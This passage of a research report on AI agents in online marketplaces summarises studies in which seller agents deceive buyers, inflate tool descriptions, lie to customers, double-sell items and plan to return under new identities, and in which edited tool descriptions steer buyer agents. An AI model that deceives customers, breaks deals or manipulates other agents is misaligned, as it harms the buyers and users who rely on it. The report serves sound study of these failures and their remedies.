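| All products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total surplus | $776 | $1,485 |

Both sides gained because sellers supplied more good products. Cheating didn't disappear, partly because the warranty was voluntary. Buyers bought everything, so a seller could still leave off the warranty and earn $6 by lying.

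Lei and colleagues then sent sellers messages about financial trouble. With warranties, sellers made no false sales when the messages were about rising platform fees, one per run when they were about debt, and 8.0 per run when they were about a price war. With ratings but no warranties, sellers had made 9.8 per run. The platform still fixed all prices, so there was no actual price war, and the wording alone seems to have weakened the sellers' response to the warranty.

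Erlei and Meub tested a stronger rule that made sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem. Every buyer then hired a seller, even in markets that lasted one round. Sellers not instructed to care about buyers still charged for the expensive treatment when they gave the cheap one, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers.

In both simulations, every valid challenge succeeded and no liable seller could leave a problem unsolved. But a real buyer may not be able to prove that a translation is poor or that a host swapped its model. If proving it costs more than the refund, buyers won't make claims, and the warranty won't deter sellers.

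### Reputation, new sellers and fake identities

Reputation gives sellers a reason to be honest if they want future business. Mittal estimates that a seller who risks being caught with probability p each round stands to lose roughly

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × p × g

in future income, where δ is its discount factor. With a 10% chance of being caught, the loss exceeds g only if δ is above about 0.91. A seller that plans to leave soon has little to lose. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site. When they questioned their own GPT-4o sellers, every one planned to exploit the end of the game, and 63% of responses showed an intention to return under a new identity. These answers reveal intentions, though, and intentions don't always lead to action.

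It is hard to choose a starting reputation for new sellers. In one version of Chiu and colleagues' market, a new agent starts with the average reputation, which counts as much as one completed job, and each job's weight falls by 15% whenever the agent completes another. If the average is 0.6 out of 1, the reputation of an agent whose work always scores 0.3 falls to about 0.34. The agent can get back to 0.6 by registering under a new name. Starting everyone at zero would make this pointless, but honest newcomers would then struggle to win their first job. Requiring a deposit at registration would make new names expensive, but it would also keep out some honest sellers.

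Established sellers may also take most of the work, because one software agent can do many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score. Separate scores let newcomers specialise, but they also give buyers fewer ratings to judge each seller by.

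Platforms also have to tell deserved complaints from mistaken ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated 30 competing sellers on a platform that saw only complaints, some of them from buyers who had received what they ordered. Honest sellers lost 9% of their sales when every complaint brought a severe penalty, and 4% under three established reputation methods. They lost none under the paper's own method, which ignored complaints up to the rate an honest seller would normally receive, plus a margin. That method also penalised highly rated sellers more for each extra complaint, on the assumption that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully.

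A dishonest seller can avoid a penalty by keeping its complaint rate within the margin allowed for mistaken complaints. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. If 60% of deceived buyers complain, a seller can deceive about 4.5% of its buyers without a penalty. If only 10% complain, it can deceive half of its buyers. Yang and colleagues also find that their method fails when complaints about dishonest sellers become too rare to distinguish from mistaken ones. This could easily happen with model inference, where buyers may not notice that an answer is slightly worse.

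Buyers must also use the reputation information they have. In Erlei and Meub's 16-round markets, some buyers could recognise individual sellers and others couldn't. When sellers had no stated goal, recognition raised the four buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, recognition lowered the buyers' total from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they would have earned by never hiring anyone. These buyers kept returning to sellers that had cheated them as long as prices were low.

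### Errors in chains of agents

Hidden quality does more damage when agents hire other agents. In Mittal's example, an agent reviewing a contract hires a second agent to extract the obligations. The second hires a third to summarise clauses, and the third hires a fourth to resolve cross-references. If each of the three hired agents is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right

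0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61%

of the time. If a check catches and corrects half the errors at each step, each step is right 92.5% of the time and the chain about 79%.

Agents built on the same model may make mistakes on the same documents. The chain could be right 55% to 85% of the time, depending on how much the agents' errors overlap. More overlap makes the chain more accurate, but it also makes errors harder to catch, because an agent hired to check the work may make the same mistake.

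## How seller agents write listings to be selected

A seller agent that can't change its price or its product can still rewrite its listing. Buyer agents that need a data source in the middle of a job often choose one from short descriptions written by the sellers. A seller can add a claim for free, and the buyer can't check it before choosing.

### Why free claims lose their meaning

Economists call such statements cheap talk. Suppose three of ten data tools can return a product's bestseller rank on Amazon. If only those three claim to return it, a buyer agent that wants the rank can pick any of them and get it. If one of the other seven also makes the claim, an agent that picks at random among the tools making it has a 75% chance of getting the rank. The chance falls to 50% with three false claims and to 30% with seven, the same as picking at random from all ten tools.

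Every seller with an incapable tool gains by mentioning the rank, because a tool whose listing omits it wins none of these buyers. The sellers of the three capable tools can't protect themselves by writing more, since the others can copy whatever they write. Their better tools then earn them nothing extra, which leads to adverse selection.

Unverifiable claims, which economists call cheap talk, can still inform buyers when sellers lose by attracting buyers their product doesn't suit. A shop that has to refund unhappy customers has a reason to admit that it doesn't stock winter coats. A vendor that earns a fee for every call to its tool, even when the call returns nothing useful, has no such reason to admit what the tool can't do. Theory predicts that this vendor will make any claim that gets its tool selected, but it doesn't predict whether a language model writing on the vendor's behalf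 will do the same.

### How much wording alone can change

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of wording by giving models a request and two tools that worked identically. One tool kept its original description and the other had an edited one, and the models saw every pair in both orders. One edit added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits, including a usage example and a claim that over 100,000 people trusted the tool, raised the ratio of edited to original use from about 7:1 to 12:1.

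Some edits worked on only some models. Naming Google as a tool's developer increased GPT-4.1's use of the tool by 43% but made no difference to use by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An edit also lost its advantage when the rival tool had been edited too. Across ten models, tools with the added sentence beat unedited tools by 81.8% to 7.3% but lost narrowly to tools with the combined edits, by 36.8% to 38.3%.

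The buyers in these tests lost nothing, because both tools worked equally well. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a case where buyers lost because of praise that makes no checkable claim, such as calling a weather forecast "world-class". When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, adding more praise raised how often one small model chose it from 16% to 51%. Praise never drew models to a tool with the wrong coverage. This comparison was a later addition to the main tests, so its results are tentative. Warning the buyer agents about sales language changed the choices of only one model in five.

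### A market for real data tools

Researchers wrote the descriptions in those experiments, but in *Toolflation* (2026), Tang, Bai and colleagues had seller agents write them and measured what buyers lost. They searched Apify, an online store for data tools, for "amazon" and "instagram", and took the ten most-used tools for each platform, with no more than one per vendor. All ten Amazon tools advertise Amazon data, but two return product details, others return search results, bestseller lists or reviews, and one is a database of sellers' contact details.

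Each question was about one of 12 fields, such as price or bestseller rank, for one of 30 products or accounts, giving 360 questions per platform. Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product and account and recorded which fields it returned. On Amazon, the most capable tool could answer 92% of the questions and the next best 83%, while four tools could answer none. Choosing a tool at random would succeed 28% of the time, and choosing perfectly would succeed 98% of the time. For Instagram, the figures were 35% and 94%.

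The buyer agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer saw ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters in a new random order, with no vendor names or usage counts. It had no memory of earlier questions. The researchers told it that all tools cost the same and barred sellers from mentioning price. Sellers could compete only through their descriptions, so the results can't show whether buyers would have preferred a cheaper tool to one with a more impressive description.

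Each tool had its own seller agent, which saw the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real output record. The agent also saw every tool's current description and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its only stated objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions included nothing about honesty or exaggeration. The first round used the vendors' original descriptions, and sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of the 19 rounds that followed.

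All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model. Combining five seller models, two buyer agents and two platforms gave 20 markets. The tools and their outputs were real, but the markets were simulated, and the researchers never published the new descriptions in the store.

### Unsupported claims and inaccurate claims

Tang and colleagues measure honesty by counting unsupported claims, where the claimed field was missing from the output record the seller had seen. They measure accuracy by counting overclaims, where the tool returned the claimed field for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts.

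A seller whose sample record contains a bestseller rank might claim that its tool returns the rank. If the tool returns one for only nine of the 30 products, the claim is inaccurate, but the sample supports it and the seller had no way to know it was wrong. If the sample has no rank but the tool returns one for 20 other products, the same claim is true but unsupported.

One record is limited evidence, and a seller might reasonably expect a field that is missing for one product to appear for another. Even the vendors' own Amazon descriptions averaged 0.5 unsupported claims. A small number of unsupported claims therefore doesn't prove dishonesty. But all the models were given the same sample records, so the records can't explain a large difference between models.

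Gemini 3.8 Flash read each description and marked which of the 12 fields it contained claims about. Because Gemini also ran some of the sellers, Claude Opus 5 repeated the task on a random sample. The two models agreed on 97% of decisions for Amazon and 99% for Instagram.

### When rewriting helped buyers and when it hurt them

With all five models, sellers came to claim more fields than the vendors had, including more overclaimed fields, which their tools usually failed to return. On Amazon, overclaimed fields rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unsupported claims ended at 0.5 to 0.7 per description with the four models, close to the vendors' level, and at about 4.5 with Gemini. The researchers call this growth in claims "toolflation", which was mild with the four models and severe with Gemini.

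The table gives results for the last five rounds. The most capable tool's share is averaged over the two buyer agents. Where success is given as a range, the range covers both agents.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Most capable tool's share, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Most capable tool's share, Instagram | Buyers' success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
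| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

Mild toolflation often helped buyers. In 11 of the 16 markets without Gemini sellers, buyers found more answers than they had with the vendors' descriptions, and their success fell by no more than seven points in any of the 16. Sellers had replaced vague phrases with the names of specific fields, which made it easier to match questions to tools. With Grok sellers on Amazon, Claude Code found 94% of the answers, more than the 92% it would have found by always using the most capable tool.

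The most capable tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, it fell from 63% to 21%, although buyers lost almost nothing because they switched to other capable tools. These shares are averages across buyer agents, which differed widely. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, Claude Code chose the most capable tool 90% of the time and Codex only 8%.

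Gemini sellers copied the most popular descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. In one Amazon round, six tools had the same opening sentence. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions, and because the list was in random order, their choices were nearly random. Tools that could answer fewer than a tenth of the questions were never selected when they used the vendors' descriptions, but after the copying they received between a quarter and two fifths of selections.

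One of these tools was the database of sellers' contact details, which couldn't answer any question. In a market with Claude Code as the buyer, its Gemini seller first described it accurately and won no selections. In round four the seller presented it as a product scraper and won ten selections, then up to 53 in later rounds. The seller twice went back to describing a contact database, and both times the selections stopped until it copied the product tools again. With each of the other four models, the same tool ended with an accurate description and no selections.

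Two features of the market made exaggeration unusually profitable. None of the 360 questions asked for sellers' contact details, so this seller had no honest way to win. A real store would have some buyers who wanted such a database. Buyers also couldn't remember which tools had failed them. The collapse under Gemini is therefore probably closer to a worst case than to what would happen in a real store. However, the other four models had the same incentive to exaggerate and mostly didn't.

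### Instructions to be honest

Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with different instructions and Claude Code as the buyer. One version added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool actually returns. Another replaced the original objective with a warning that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. These are averages for the last five rounds with Gemini sellers:

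| Instruction | Unsupported claims per description | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|
| Be selected more often | 3.9 | 41% |
| The same, plus the sentence on accuracy | 0.8 | 94% |
| Revenue depends on selection | 5.4 | 30% |

GPT-5.6 Sol sellers behaved almost identically with all three. The extra sentence costs nothing, but the vendor has to add it and buyers get most of the benefit. All ten sellers also received it at once. If nine wrote accurate listings and the tenth exaggerated, the tenth might win more often than it would if all ten exaggerated.

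Honesty instructions were much less effective in the simulation by Yang and colleagues, where merchant agents wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. The researchers told the merchants to be honest but also to win the sale or beat a rival. Between 63% and 80% of the attributes the merchants added were false, depending on the model and how the pressure was worded. Across six phrasings of the honesty instruction, the false share ranged from 43% to 93%. Only a warning that false claims would damage the merchant's reputation made a substantial difference, and only with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

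The false claims also worked on buyer agents, which chose a listing padded with invented features over an honest one for the same product at least about 80% of the time. Invented awards had also led two small models to buy in Microsoft's simulated marketplace.

Several differences between the studies could explain why an honesty instruction worked on the tool sellers but not on the merchants. The merchants were told to beat a rival and ran on older models. They also saw only some of their product's true attributes and had to guess at the rest, while the tool sellers could check each claim against an output record. Tang and colleagues didn't test the accuracy sentence together with the warning about revenue, a combination closer to the merchants' situation.

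Merchant agents kept inventing attributes at almost the same rate after complaints lowered their reputation and cut their sales. They invented fewer only when Yang and colleagues also gave them a short reminder, after their score had fallen, to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. The reminder didn't mention honesty. When merchants kept it for the rest of the run, the share of false attributes fell by about 60 percentage points with the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points with the other two. A marketplace can impose the penalty, but it would depend on sellers to add the reminder, because they control what their agents read.

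### Lying to a customer directly

A seller agent that writes a listing never meets the buyers it misleads, but *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that talk to the person they might deceive. Each agent worked in customer service for a company that preferred not to give customers what they were owed, such as a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the researchers asked the same model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and they counted a lie only if the model had answered correctly. This rules out ignorance of the entitlement, which makes it a stricter check than comparing a claim with one sample record.

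Eighteen models made false claims in about a quarter of cases on average when given a business incentive but no instruction to lie. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half of cases. An explicit instruction to lie raised the average to about 69%, but GPT-5.5 refused every time.

Claude and GPT models were restrained both here and in the tool market. DeepSeek models were inconsistent, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash added few unsupported claims to its listings. The comparison is loose because the model versions differ, but it suggests that a model's honesty in conversation may not predict its honesty in a listing.

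The customers were also language models, and the researchers set how suspicious each one was. Among the 11 models that lied most, agents lied equally often to trusting and suspicious customers, but suspicious customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting ones caught 32%.

### When the platform also gains

Sellers control the text of a listing, but the marketplace decides where it appears. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso simulated six sellers and a platform, each learning by trial and error which choices raised its own profits. Sellers chose how manipulative to make their descriptions and how much to bid for prominence. The platform chose how much weight its ranking gave those bids relative to quality, which products received badges, and whether to show a decoy, a poor option that makes another product look better. The buyer agent was a formula with fixed biases,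 not a language model.

Compared with an honest market, consumer surplus fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than the 17.4% expected if the two effects simply added up. The platform and the sellers never communicated, but each gained from exploiting the same biases, and the platform's ranking put products where manipulative wording worked best.

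When only sellers manipulated, buyers benefited because the platform still ranked products by quality. The best products held the top places, where the model makes manipulative wording most effective. This is a more likely explanation than Affonso's, which is that sellers of better products earn more per sale and can therefore afford to put more into their descriptions. The published profit formula charges sellers only for bids, so manipulation is free.

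Ranking by a mixture of quality and bids didn't reverse this benefit, even when bids counted for two thirds of the ranking. Ranking entirely by bids turned it into a loss of about 69%. Affonso tested nothing in between, so the benefit could become a loss at any weight on bids between two thirds and 100%.

These numbers depend on the simulation's overly strong position bias. When the buyer agent considered only price and quality, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

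But severe toolflation could recreate the strong bias. Once the descriptions looked alike, buyers chose the first tool on the list most of the time. Tang and colleagues shuffled the order, so no seller could buy first place. If a platform had sold it, the highest bidder might have won most selections. A platform that sells prominent positions therefore has little reason to stop sellers from copying one another.

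### Showing what a tool has returned

Faghih and colleagues argue that training models to ignore sales language would help only in part, because a tool's description has no fixed connection to what the tool does. They suggest giving buyer agents records of each tool's past behaviour, collected from other agents and combined by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Tang and colleagues propose getting records directly from the platform, which already sees its tools run and could show the fields each one returns beside its description.

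Buyers could then check a seller's claim to return the bestseller rank. In economic theory, sellers with good records have a reason to share verifiable evidence of them, and buyers can infer that sellers who share none have worse records. Even a short record would expose the contact database, because a tool that returned the rank for half of all products would have only about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row.

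Testing can be cheap too. Running all 20 tools on every product and account cost $8.94, or about 45 cents per tool, though the researchers also had to write the inputs by hand. A platform could test a new tool before listing it, so newcomers wouldn't start without a record. It should run the same requests on every tool, because otherwise a tool that buyers use mostly for famous products will look better than one they use for obscure ones.

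A record that a tool returned a field doesn't show that the value was correct, and buyer agents are poor at judging whether it was. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 models tools that returned plausible but wrong results. On average, the models adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time with every kind of tool, and 68% of the time with web search. Some did so after questioning the result or even stating the correct answer in their reasoning. Buyer agents asked to report success would therefore credit tools for wrong answers. A platform can check a bestseller rank against Amazon's own page, but it has no such reference for a translation.

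*Advertising to Agents* recommends going further by listing capabilities and limits in a fixed format, hiding sellers' sales text from buyer agents and shuffling the order. Hiding all free text would have a drawback, since rewritten descriptions helped buyers in most of the mild markets. A store could instead keep the text and have software remove any field that the tool's record doesn't support. Neither Faghih and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested whether buyer agents would give a record more weight than a confidently worded claim beside it.

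## How agents break the deals they make

When a buyer and a seller both confirm a deal, the marketplace's records show only that they agreed to call it finished. They don't show whether the seller owned the item, whether its condition matched the listing, or whether it reached the buyer. A platform can therefore count a sale as complete even when the buyer has paid for an item that another buyer already has.

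*BazaarBench*, the simulation of second-hand trade, keeps its own record of who holds each item and what condition it is in. The researchers can compare the agents' promises with that record to find deals that both sides confirmed but the seller couldn't honour.

### One tablet and two buyers

In one run, a seller agent using GPT-5.5 had a single Galaxy Tab 2 tablet to sell. The simulation moves in two-hour steps, and everything happened within a day:

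1. The seller promised the tablet to a first buyer for $27.
2. Four hours later, it offered the tablet to a second buyer as a backup.
3. Two hours after that, the second buyer accepted.
4. Four hours later, the seller noted in its reasoning that it had "a potential double sale situation which is problematic". It completed the first sale anyway.
5. After another six hours, it confirmed its side of the second sale too.

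The second buyer inspected the tablet before confirming. But inspection in this simulation only returns the condition stored with the listing, so it could give a normal result for a tablet that was gone.

People who sell second-hand goods also line up backup buyers, which does no harm if the backup knows the first sale may go ahead. The simulated platform has no separate status for a backup, so once the second buyer accepted, both buyers had equally firm deals.

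A seller using GPT-5.4 mini had already sold a phone charger when it posted a new listing and agreed to sell the same charger to three more buyers at $10.67 each. While arranging the third handover, it made counteroffers to three other buyers. The platform later recorded all three agreed sales as complete.

### The markets and the six kinds of failure

The researchers first ran three base markets for 30 simulated days. All 100 agents in a market used the same model, which was GPT-5.4 mini in one market, GPT-5.5 in another and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the third. The goods came from a public sample of eBay listings priced between $1 and $5,000. Each agent started with three to eight items, something to buy, and price limits for buying and selling.

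The researchers then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days. In each copy, a tested model took over the same 20 agents, while the other 80 kept the original model. Combining five tested models, three base markets and three sets of instructions gave 45 continuations.

In the ordinary condition, agents were instructed to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and keep personal information private. Even this condition put some pressure on them to close deals, because they were also instructed to take profitable actions immediately and to keep pressing committed buyers to complete the purchase.

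The table defines the six kinds of failure and adds up the results for the five tested models under ordinary instructions:

| Failure | What counts | Attempted | Carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated condition | A seller lists a "good" phone as "like new" | 9 | 2 |
| Item not owned | A seller lists something it doesn't have | 34 | 7 |
| Double commitment | A seller promises one item to several buyers | 71 | 58 |
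| Premature confirmation | Either side tries to confirm before the meetup without an inspection, or before the delivery date | 188 | 88 |
| Privacy leak | An agent shares or requests personal details, suggests paying or talking elsewhere, or sends a photo without privacy protection | 1,011 | 269 |
| False reputation claim | An agent claims ratings that its profile doesn't show | 26 | 0 |

The researchers track each failure through five stages. A failure is considered if the agent plans it in its recorded reasoning, and attempted if the agent takes the action, even if the platform blocks it. It reaches another participant if the platform accepts the action, and is acted upon if the other agent responds. It is carried through if it leads to the result defined for that type of failure. A double commitment is carried through if at least two of the deals complete or one of them collapses, so a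 seller that apologises to its second buyer and cancels is counted the same way as one that confirms both sales.

### Failures under ordinary instructions

All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, and the platform accepted 68 of the 71 attempts. In 141 of the 916 deals that tested sellers made (15.4%), both sides confirmed the sale even though the item was missing or its condition had been overstated. The share was almost the same in the original base markets, at 491 of 3,207 deals (15.3%).

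In 126 of the 141 failed sales, the seller had already used the item in another sale. In 13, the seller never had the item, and in the other two, the seller overstated its condition. Outright fraud therefore explains few of the failures.

Privacy leaks were the most common failure, but how often they occurred depended on what agents were doing. GPT-5.5 chose privacy protection for 150 of the 156 photos it sent, while GPT-OSS-120B chose it for none of its 61. The photos were text descriptions, some of which included a house number or location. The privacy setting didn't change them, so the result shows only whether an agent chose to protect its user, not whether the protection would have worked. GPT-5.5's other 285 attempts were messages, none of which led to an exchange of personal details or a deal paid for elsewhere.

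Premature confirmation was the most common failure that agents carried through in the DeepSeek base market, with 321 cases in 30 days. A buyer that confirms before a parcel is due can no longer easily withhold approval if the parcel never comes. In the other two base markets, the most common failures carried through were double commitments with GPT-5.5 and privacy leaks with GPT-5.4 mini.

### What deadlines changed

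In the second condition, the researchers told the 20 agents to complete three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. They also said the agent's owner had to pay $400 by the end of the five days, and capped what the agent could spend on each purchase. They did not tell agents to break any rules.

Deals involving the tested agents rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model tried to promise the same item to several buyers more often than before:

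| Model | Double commitments attempted, ordinary → deadlines | Failed sales, ordinary | Failed sales, deadlines | Failed sales, hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 → 30 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 → 15 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28 → 37 | 15.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 → 12 | 17.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 → 13 | 19.7% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
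| All five | 71 → 107 | 15.4% | 13.8% | 33.4% |

A sale counts as failed here if both sides confirmed it even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated. The failure rate is the share of all the tested sellers' deals that failed.

Under deadlines, attempts to promise something twice rose by 51%, while the tested sellers' deals rose by 18%. More deals give a seller more chances to do this, but that explains only part of the increase. The share of failed sales didn't rise, and attempted privacy leaks fell from 1,011 to 884, so deadlines made agents worse at keeping track of their promises but not more careless in general.

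The extra deals brought the agents' owners little extra money. Excluding sales that a proper inspection should have stopped, completed sales rose from 647 to 770, but revenue rose only from $55,855 to $57,262. The number of agents that raised $400 in time fell from 37 to 30 out of 300. An owner who sets a target for the number of sales may just get more low-priced sales.

### What hostile instructions changed

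In the third condition, the researchers told the 20 agents to extract money from the others. The suggested tactics included listing items they didn't own, overstating condition, listing one item several times and asking for personal details. The ordinary instructions still banned lying, so each model had to follow either the ban or the suggested tactics.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini mostly followed the ordinary rules, and the small increases in their failed sales could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's attempts to overstate an item's condition or list items it didn't own rose from 4 to 746, DeepSeek's from 1 to 358 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 2 to 156. One GPT-OSS-120B agent listed a like-new Dyson vacuum it had never owned. It asked the buyer for a phone number seven times and for prepayment six times, then accepted $150.

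A model that refused to cheat could still be careless. GPT-5.5 resisted the hostile instructions but made nearly twice as many double commitments under deadlines. GPT-5.4 mini listed items it didn't own 22 times under both ordinary and hostile instructions. Its recorded reasoning never mentioned ownership, so its owner would need a check on stock more than a better rule about honesty.

Average weekly earnings rose from $20 per agent under ordinary instructions to $33 under hostile ones. About $9 of the increase came from items the sellers never had. These earnings include full payment for items that buyers would never receive, so the researchers recalculated them as if an inspection had revealed the problem and the buyer had refused. Average earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under hostile ones, and GPT-5.4's fell from $21.95 to $6.85.

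The buyers' behaviour gives some support to that assumption. In 38 deals under hostile instructions, inspection showed the item to be in worse condition than the listing stated, and buyers cancelled 31 of those deals. The earnings figures are weak evidence in any case, because neither difference in earnings is distinguishable from zero unless the calculation leaves out items whose recorded cost was more than ten times the sale price.

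### How much of the failure comes from the platform

Accepting an offer on the simulated platform doesn't reserve the item. The researchers chose this design because buyers and sellers on real second-hand sites often arrange deals by message. But the agent then has to track which items are still available, which an ordinary online shop does with a stock database. Marking each item as taken when the first buyer accepted could have prevented most of the 126 repeat sales under ordinary instructions. It would have helped less under hostile instructions, because 194 of the 370 failed sales involved only an overstated condition or an item the seller never had.

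Sellers could check their accepted deals and scheduled meetups, but no field showed whether a particular item was already promised or sold. Under ordinary instructions, tested agents saw two or more accepted deals for one listing on 207 occasions, and on 34 of those they accepted or countered another offer.

The double-commitment results rest mainly on inventory records. The language model GPT-5 judged premature confirmations, private messages and reputation claims, with access to each agent's underlying model and instructions. People who relabelled 200 of its decisions agreed with 94% of them. That is good agreement, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-5 judged agents with hostile instructions more harshly because of those instructions.

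Each continuation ran only once and involved no physical goods, whereas people in Project Deal exchanged the items their agents had sold. The 15.4% figure is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often agents would fail on a live site.

### Testing ways to make agents keep their word

Some agents break deals on purpose, and a stock record can't stop a seller from taking payment and sending nothing. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared seven remedies in a barter market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods. Production lowered an agent's utility by 1 unit, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen instructed every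 agent to care only about its own utility.

Each market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added four programs that always cheated after round 50, another four after round 100 and eight more after round 150, when they made up almost half the market. Agents could send messages in every version. The last column shows the average total utility of an agent that wasn't one of these cheats:

| Remedy | How it works | Utility |
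|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Neutral software carries out the exchange if both sides choose it | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents cut ties with cheats and request new partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | Software warns, fines or suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No formal remedy | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed deal pays the other 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
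| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to file, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

When both agents choose mediation, the software swaps their goods simultaneously, so neither can cheat. Agents used mediation for 57.8% of trades, and Ng and Shen report no defections in the rest. That second finding presumably covers only trades between honest agents, because the planted cheats always defected.

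The study doesn't give defection rates for most of the other remedies, so utility is only an indirect sign of how well they stopped cheating. Mediation brought gains, but agents made fewer trades with it than with messages alone (8,330 compared with 12,563) and shared the gains less equally than under governance. Mediation was also free in the simulation, whereas a real intermediary would charge for it.

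Contracts did badly partly because each one needed a proposal, a review and two signatures. Agents completed only 2,717 trades in that market and broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due. The fixed penalty of 6 may also have been too small for large deals, since an agent that withholds four units can hope to exchange them elsewhere for goods worth 12.

Sanctions and complaints already produced far less utility than messages alone in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Ng and Shen argue that agents were reluctant to give up utility to punish others. But a remedy that nobody uses should barely change utility, so agents may have wasted utility punishing one another, or the extra options may have disrupted their trading.

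The ranking is uncertain because each market ran only once. In a later test, the researchers replaced the simple cheats with language-model saboteurs. With the first version of these saboteurs, honest agents' utility rose by 14%, almost as much as mediation's lead over changing partners. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs gave other agents more chances to trade, but variation between runs could also explain the increase.

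The most damaging saboteurs lowered utility by 13.3%. They cited real trades and added accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in rounds 51 to 100. Mediation can guarantee a trade that two agents have agreed to, but it can't make them willing to trade with each other.

Contracts did much better in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which six models played four standard games where each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate. Without a remedy, the models achieved on average 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 23% to 32% with reputation, 59% when the same players met repeatedly, 70% with mediation and 80% with contracts.

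In these games, the players voted on a single contract, and if they accepted it, software made the payments. Ng and Shen's agents had to negotiate a new contract for each trade. Together, the results suggest that contracts work when they are easy to agree on and enforced automatically, which favours standard terms supplied by the marketplace. The choice of model also matters, as GPT-4o, the oldest model in the games, reached only 45% with contracts.

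### Reserving the stock and the money

Reservation would have stopped the second sale of the tablet before any question of punishment arose. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, set out a procedure for an airline's agent that books hotel rooms for stranded passengers:

1. The hotel makes an offer that fixes the rooms, price, cancellation terms and deadline. If it changes anything, that creates a new offer.
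2. The airline's software checks that it can afford the most the offer could cost, sets that amount aside and records its acceptance of this exact offer.
3. The hotel's software checks that it still has the rooms. It then either allocates them and confirms, or closes the offer for good.
4. The airline keeps the money aside until it knows which of the two happened.

The two checks are simple sums:

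money already committed + money set aside + this offer ≤ budget

rooms already allocated + rooms in this offer ≤ rooms available

For the tablet, the second check is 1 + 1 ≤ 1, which is false, so the software would have refused to confirm the second sale. The check and the allocation have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two buyers could accept at the same moment, and both checks would pass before either sale had reserved the tablet.

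The airline can't release the money it reserved for the rooms just because the deadline has passed. The hotel may have confirmed in time but had its message arrive late, in which case the airline owes for the rooms. Waiting for a definite answer avoids spending the same money twice, but a lost connection could tie up part of the budget for hours.

Eberhardt and Habiba have built only the messaging part of their system, not the reservation procedure. The procedure would prevent overselling only if every sale went through it. A hotel that sells the same rooms through another website could still overbook, and someone who lists a tablet on two second-hand sites could still sell it twice.

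### Escrow and proof of delivery

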